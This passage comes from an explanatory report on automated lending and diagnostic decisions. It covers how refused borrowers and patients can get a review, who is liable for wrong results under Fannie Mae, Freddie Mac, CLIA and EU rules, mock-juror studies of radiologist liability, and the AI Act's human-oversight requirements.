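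New information probably matters most to whether a review changes a decision. A reviewer who sees an income of $5,600 in our borrower's file will reach the same answer as the software, even if they don't defer to it, as reviewers tend to. A payslip would change the answer, but the borrower won't know to send one unless the lender has explained that income was the problem. A right to review is therefore much less useful without specific reasons for the decision.

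No regulator in the US, the EU or the UK appears to publish how often people ask for a review of an automated lending decision, or how often the decision changes. The closest figure is from the Federal Trade Commission's study, in which about four in five people who disputed something in their credit reports got some change. That is encouraging, but it measures corrections by credit bureaus rather than refusals reversed by lenders. Lenders could supply the missing figures by recording each request, whether the decision changed, and whether the reason was a corrected input, new information or a different judgement. If most changes came from corrected inputs, lenders would know to print those inputs in the first letter.

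Comparing people's challenges to decisions can also reveal faults that affect many of them. Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* (2026) notes that complaints to the CFPB about credit reporting rose from about 70,000 a month in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, and that the most common concerned inaccurate information. This does not mean that errors rose as sharply, and the CFPB considers its complaint system badly flawed. Still, complaints from many lenders' customers could expose a fault that each lender sees only once or twice. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that the CFPB has stopped publishing the text of complaints, so outsiders can no longer search it for such patterns.

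Surveys suggest that borrowers want to be able to reach a person, though companies with an interest in the answer ran several of them. Lower, a mortgage lender, surveyed 1,000 American consumers in September 2026. *Nearly half of Americans comfortable with AI mortgage decisions* (Once, 2026) reports that 49.2% were comfortable with AI approving or denying a mortgage, while 64.7% were comfortable with AI determining whether they qualify. These are almost the same thing, so the wording affected the answers. Access to a human would make 49.1% of respondents more comfortable, and human review of major AI decisions would do so for 38.1%. Only 7% would turn to an AI assistant alone if a problem threatened the closing.

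Cotality, which sells property data and software to lenders, found that 55% of homebuyers preferred a human when getting a mortgage, up from 46% a year earlier. Consumer Reports, a consumer-protection non-profit, reported that about 75% of consumers worried about AI causing bias or unfair treatment in finance and only 8% thought current laws protected them adequately. None of these figures measures what people want after a refusal, when a review matters most.

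According to an article on WTOP's site, Colorado amended its AI law in 2026 to require companies to tell consumers in advance that automated technology could influence a decision, and to explain how the technology will use their data. The state has since published draft regulations (Ballard Spahr).

### Patients who are told "normal"

A patient whose scan comes back normal has no refusal to contest, and the good news gives them no reason to question it. Unlike a borrower, who knows their own income, the patient usually has no private knowledge to check the result against. They may also not know that no specialist looked at the scan.

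Disclosure rules cover only some cases. Federal rules require a US laboratory report to include the patient's identity and the result, among other things, but not whether a person checked it. Every US mammogram report must name the physician who interpreted the mammogram. Since September 2025, Texas has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California requires clinical messages written by generative AI to carry a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. That is close to what a patient would need, but the rule may not cover software that only sorts images into normal and abnormal, because such software does not write messages.

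European law is stricter about health data. Article 22 permits solely automated decisions based on it only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. It is less clear whether a report that an X-ray is normal counts as a decision with a significant effect, since nothing happens to the patient as a result, but if the report is wrong, the delay in diagnosis could affect the patient very significantly.

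Most patients seem to want a person involved. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Yfke Ongena and colleagues at the University of Groningen surveyed 922 Dutch women about breast screening for a 2021 study, and 78% agreed that a human check was necessary. Both surveys are old for a technology that changes this fast, and neither gave respondents figures on how many cancers the software or the radiologists missed, which might shift opinions in either direction.

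A hospital could let patients ask for a radiologist to read an image that software had cleared. This would respect their wishes but find few errors, since only one in 5,000 of the cleared mammograms in the earlier screening example contained a cancer. Radiologists would find more errors if women with symptoms were more likely to ask, but those women need a doctor's examination more than a second reading of the same image.

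Telling patients what the software did not check may do more good than offering a second reading. Someone whose retinal photographs showed no diabetic eye disease should know that the software did not check for glaucoma, and someone whose mole was classed as benign should know that the software assessed only that mole. This information is useful because patients notice blurred vision or a new mark on the skin before anyone else does.

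Patients can also ask questions after a missed diagnosis. When a woman in England develops breast cancer between screenings, the screening programme re-examines her earlier mammograms and offers to tell her what it found. If software alone had cleared those images, she would need to know that no radiologist had read them at the time.

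## Deciding who answers for a wrong decision

If software misses a woman's cancer on a mammogram that no radiologist read, she can't hold a radiologist responsible. She could blame the company that made the software, the hospital that used it without human review, or the person who chose the release threshold, and each of them could blame the others. Mortgage lenders have less room to dispute responsibility, because their contracts with the companies that buy their loans settle most of the question.

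### What a lender promises about a loan

A lender that sells a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac promises that the loan meets the buyer's rules and that the information about it is true. These promises are called representations and warranties. If one proves false, the buyer can make the lender buy the loan back or cover the loss, without showing that the lender was careless. A lender breaks its promise if it passes on a well-forged payslip, just as it does if its staff mistype the income.

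Suppose a lender has to buy back a $300,000 loan and recovers only $240,000 after foreclosure. If it normally earns $2,000 on a loan, the $60,000 loss cancels its profit on 30 others. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac demanded so many buybacks after the 2008 crisis that lenders became wary of borrowers who barely met the rules. For loans sold since 2013, the two companies have released lenders from many of their promises about a loan once the borrower has paid on time for three years, but lenders are still responsible in cases such as fraud or a breach of lending law.

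Automation moved part of the risk from the lender to Fannie Mae, which buys the loan. When Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU) software approves a loan, Fannie Mae does not hold the lender responsible for DU's assessment of the borrower, provided the data was accurate and the lender met the conditions in DU's findings. Since 2016, Fannie Mae has also relieved lenders of responsibility for income, employment and savings data that DU validates against a data supplier's records. This relief covers only the data DU validated, and a lender loses it by ignoring evidence that the data was wrong.

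| What went wrong | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Staff typed $6,500 for a borrower who earns $5,600, and nobody validated it | The lender |
| A payroll database wrongly showed $6,500, and DU validated it | Fannie Mae |
| DU validated $6,500, but the lender had a payslip showing $5,600 | The lender |
| The data was accurate, but DU underestimated the risk | Fannie Mae |
| DU overestimated the risk, and the lender refused a good borrower | The borrower |

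Representations and warranties don't protect the borrower in the last row, because they are promises to the buyer of a loan and no loan was made. A lender can therefore lose $60,000 by wrongly approving a borrower, but only a sale by wrongly refusing one. This fits Gao and colleagues' suggestion that lenders avoided manual underwriting partly because they feared paying for an underwriter's mistake.

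A refused borrower will also find it hard to sue the maker of the software. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), a couple had sold their home for less than they owed, but Fannie Mae's DU software treated the sale as a foreclosure, which counts more heavily against a borrower. They argued that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, and so had a legal duty to take care over accuracy. A federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that Fannie Mae supplied the tool but lenders used it to assess borrowers.

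### Freddie Mac's and Fannie Mae's rules on AI

Lenders now use their own AI alongside DU, for example to read tax returns, and both companies have written rules for it. Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) announces "a comprehensive governance framework" for AI and machine learning, in force since March 3, 2026. The bulletin covers the framework in one paragraph, and two sections of Freddie Mac's guide for lenders set out the duties. American Banker's *Freddie Mac updates selling guide to mandate AI policies* reports that lenders must show they have working processes to identify, measure and manage AI risks, and must monitor their AI tools for threats to data integrity.

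The most expensive part may be an indemnity. According to KPMG's *GSE Guidance on AI*, a lender must compensate the buyer for all liabilities, losses and damages arising from the lender's use of AI. KPMG sells advice on such rules and so has a reason to stress the risk, but the wording is broad. Representations and warranties concern facts about a particular loan, whereas this indemnity could also cover a lawsuit over how a lender's software treated applicants. A lender that buys its software from a vendor may be unable to pass the cost on, because software contracts often cap what the vendor has to pay.

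Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), also known as Lender Letter LL-2026-04, took effect on August 6, 2026. The version of April 8 requires a lender to:

- have policies on how it develops, uses and maintains AI, and on how it measures and manages the risks
- explain the policies to the staff whose work involves AI
- give the policies an owner, who must review them at least once a year
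- hold vendors and subcontractors to standards that are no less protective
- tell Fannie Mae promptly, on request, what AI it uses, for what purpose and with what safeguards.

The April letter doesn't require a person to review each decision. It also sets no maximum error rate and doesn't specify how many files to audit. The yearly review covers only the policies, so a lender could complete it without recalculating any refusals. The letter doesn't define AI or specify whether running an application through DU counts as using it.

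Fannie Mae updated the letter on October 21, 2026. Its list of announcements, *Selling Policy Communications*, gives the date but doesn't describe the change, so a lender that based its policies on the April text should check them against the current version.

The letter also binds lenders to Fannie Mae's *Information Security and Business Resiliency Supplement*. The 2025 edition makes each lender put a senior executive in charge of information security and have a corporate officer confirm in writing every year that the lender complies. That is stricter than the April letter, which doesn't require the owner of the AI policies to be senior or to sign anything. The current edition adds a section on AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", and lenders have until January 18, 2027 to comply in full.

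### What bank examiners look for

Federal bank regulators have loosened their guidance. From 2011, examiners used a document called SR 11-7 to judge how banks built and tested their models. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as one that banks should fit to their own size and risks.

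Like the old guidance, SR 26-2 covers testing, monitoring and software bought from vendors. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. A bank therefore has more guidance on a 1990s-style statistical scorecard than on a language model that reads an applicant's tax return.

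SR 26-2 also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. An error like the one in Wells Fargo's fee calculation could fall outside the guidance, unless the calculation was part of a larger model.

The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4, 2026, when it issued a framework for examiners who review generative and agentic AI. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the most critical of four tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists factors examiners may consider, including how much harm a wrong decision does, whether the bank can reverse it and how independently the system acts. By these criteria, a simple program that acts alone can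 be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts memos.

The framework creates no new requirements either. Its most useful suggestion is that, after a failure, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent check that the bank has finished putting things right.

None of this applies directly to independent mortgage companies, which aren't banks and make a large share of American home loans. The terms set by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac matter more for them.

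### Discrimination that nobody intended

A lender can also be liable for software that is accurate on average but rejects applicants from one group far more often than those from another. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an applicant must show that a particular policy caused the gap, but doesn't have to prove that the lender meant to discriminate. The lender can reply that the policy serves a valid purpose, such as predicting default, but the applicant can still win by showing that another policy would serve that purpose with less harm to the group.

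Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give it low priority, and that July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In July 2026 the CFPB removed the same doctrine, under the name "effects test," from Regulation B.

The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. HUD proposed in January 2026 to delete its own regulation on the subject, but an agency can't overturn the Court's reading of the statute. Refused mortgage applicants can therefore still sue lenders, though they would have to find out which part of the software caused the disparity, and that won't be in the lender's refusal letter.

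States can also act against lenders. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest, a student lender, for $2.5 million. She alleged that its underwriting model penalised applicants for the average default rate at their college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested the model for this effect. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing. Lenders that dropped such tests when federal enforcement faded could face similar claims, because a borrower or a state can bring one years after the decision.

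### The laboratory director

Responsibility for a wrong decision is clearer in American laboratories than at lenders, because the law assigns it to a specific person. Under CLIA, every laboratory must have a director who is responsible for the quality of its results, even when the director delegates the work. If the government revokes a laboratory's certificate, its owner and director may not own or run any laboratory for two years.

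When software releases a potassium result, it follows rules that the laboratory director approved, and no technologist signs for that result. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits many laboratories, expects the director to approve this automatic release, called autoverification, in writing. It also expects the laboratory to test the rules before using them and after changes. The international standard for medical laboratories, ISO 15189, also calls for a way to suspend automatic release quickly.

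If a rule never fires because someone typed a letter in the wrong case, as happened in the Chinese laboratory group, the laboratory's director should answer for it, since testing the rule would have exposed the mistake. The software vendor's program applied the rule as written, and the technologist on duty never saw the result. The director is still responsible when the laboratory buys ready-made rules from a vendor, because the director has to approve them for that laboratory's patients and analysers.

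It makes little sense to hold the director responsible for other errors. If a nurse swaps two tubes and both sets of results look normal, neither the rules nor the staff could have been expected to detect the swap. The hospital is responsible as the nurse's employer. If the analyser gives wrong readings on good samples, the manufacturer may be liable, although the laboratory should have noticed the fault from its daily control samples. The treating doctor is responsible for noticing that a result doesn't fit the patient's condition, but can't be expected to know whose blood was in the tube.

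### What the approval of a device covers

A technologist, a pathologist or a radiologist used to sign for an image or a slide, but nobody signs for an autonomous result. A clinic that uses LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) gets its report from the software, and the American billing code for this kind of test describes an automated analysis with no physician's interpretation. The family doctor who ordered the test can't be expected to see bleeding in the retina that only an eye specialist would recognise. But a doctor who relied on a clear report and ignored a patient's complaint of blurred vision would still be at fault.

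American Medical Association policy says developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for a misdiagnosis and carry insurance for it. Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, has said it does. Such a promise depends on the clinic using the product as directed and on the company still being in business when the patient sues.

A regulator's approval covers a particular use. The US authorisation of IDx-DR specified the camera model and the kind of patient. A clinic that uses a different camera or tests other patients takes on a risk that the regulator never assessed. The approval also does not establish that the clinic's staff take good photographs, or that anyone makes sure patients with a positive result see a specialist.

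Federal approval can make a device's manufacturer harder to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the strictest kind of federal approval blocks most claims under state law that a device was unsafe. AutoPap, the machine that filed cervical slides without human review, had this kind of approval. IDx-DR came to market through a different route, for new lower-risk devices, which gives manufacturers less certain protection from these claims. When a patient can't sue the manufacturer, the laboratory or hospital becomes the obvious defendant.

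European law is making it easier to hold software manufacturers liable. A 2024 directive on product liability treats software as a product, so a patient injured by defective software won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can also presume the defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data but not purely financial loss, so it will do more for a patient whose tumour was missed by faulty software than for a borrower who was wrongly refused a mortgage by it.

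### Jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

When a radiologist still reads the image, the software's answer can become evidence against them. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some were told that software had missed it too, while others were told that software had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed.

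| Missed finding | Sided with the patient when software also missed it | Sided with the patient when software had flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Disagreeing with the software hurt the radiologist's case, but agreeing with it gave little protection. Results when the two agreed were not significantly different from those of participants who read a version without AI. Telling participants how often the software was wrong tended to help the radiologist. The percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts because participants read short descriptions alone, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates. The difference between the groups is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned a version.

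Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the software's result also seems to matter. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, participants judged a case in which software had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. About 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the software's result already visible, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had first read it unaided. Hospitals that ask radiologists to record their own judgement first, to limit automation bias, may therefore also protect them in court.

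These findings give radiologists a reason to follow software that is usually wrong. In the earlier screening example, only one in 68 referred mammograms contained a cancer, so a radiologist who rejected every referral would be right about 67 of every 68. But any lawsuit would be about a missed cancer, and the jury would hear that the software had flagged it. A radiologist who thinks about this will recall more healthy women for tests.

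The incentive is similar in treatment decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 mock jurors a case about a drug dose. The jurors judged doctors who followed the AI's advice to give the standard treatment to be more reasonable than those who rejected it. Doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment.

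### Blaming the nearest person

That radiologist may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

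One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish gives more weight to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment. The pilots did make serious mistakes, so her argument is about how people divide the blame, but two or three accidents can't show how often people divide it unfairly.

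But the conditions she describes are common in lending and testing. A technologist who spends seven seconds on each request, or an underwriter with a long queue and a manager who counts finished files, can be the last person to handle a wrong decision without having a real chance to stop it. The juror experiments are consistent with her argument, but the jurors judged the radiologist's conduct, so the results can't show how they would divide blame between the radiologist and a hospital or software company.

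Others see a named person as the best safeguard available. If the whole organisation is responsible for a mistake, every employee can assume that somebody else checked, but a person whose own career is at risk has a reason to ask for tests and to refuse to go ahead without them. Finkelstein (2026) writes in *Wither AI* that the US law on licensing loan officers doesn't require a licence for an AI loan officer, but that regulators and other laws still call for a responsible person.

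Making a named person answer for failures can work when that person is senior. British banks, for example, must name an executive for each major area of responsibility. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulator fined the bank and later fined its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the sister company was ready. Unlike a branch employee, he had the authority to demand better evidence from that company. But the bank had already named him when the failure happened, so his case doesn't prove that naming people prevents failures.

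Elish objects to blaming people who lack control, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A laboratory director who can test and suspend the rules can reasonably be held responsible, but a night-shift technologist cannot, at least for results the software never showed them. By the same reasoning, a hospital that lets software clear mammograms should name as responsible whoever approved the release threshold, and a lender should name whoever can switch its software off. Fannie Mae's requirement that AI policies have an owner falls short, because the owner may have no power over the software.

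### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is meant to give people the power to overrule high-risk AI systems, which include software for judging a person's creditworthiness and most diagnostic software. A company that sells such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The bank or hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

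The Act is more demanding than the April version of Fannie Mae's letter, which doesn't mention authority, but it doesn't require a person to check every decision. Oversight has to suit the system's risk, its autonomy and how people use it. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. A hospital could therefore argue that a radiologist who audits a sample of cleared X-rays, and can suspend the software, is overseeing it. Courts and regulators haven't yet decided whether that is enough.

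The Act's definition of AI also leaves out programs that only follow rules people wrote. Most autoverification would fall outside it, and a fee calculation like Wells Fargo's might too.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, gave lenders and hospitals more time to prepare for their duties under the AI Act. It moved the start date for credit scoring from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Meanwhile, data protection law often lets a European borrower refused by software alone ask for a person to reconsider the decision. That review starts only when the borrower complains, whereas the AI Act will require someone to monitor the system before any complaint is made.
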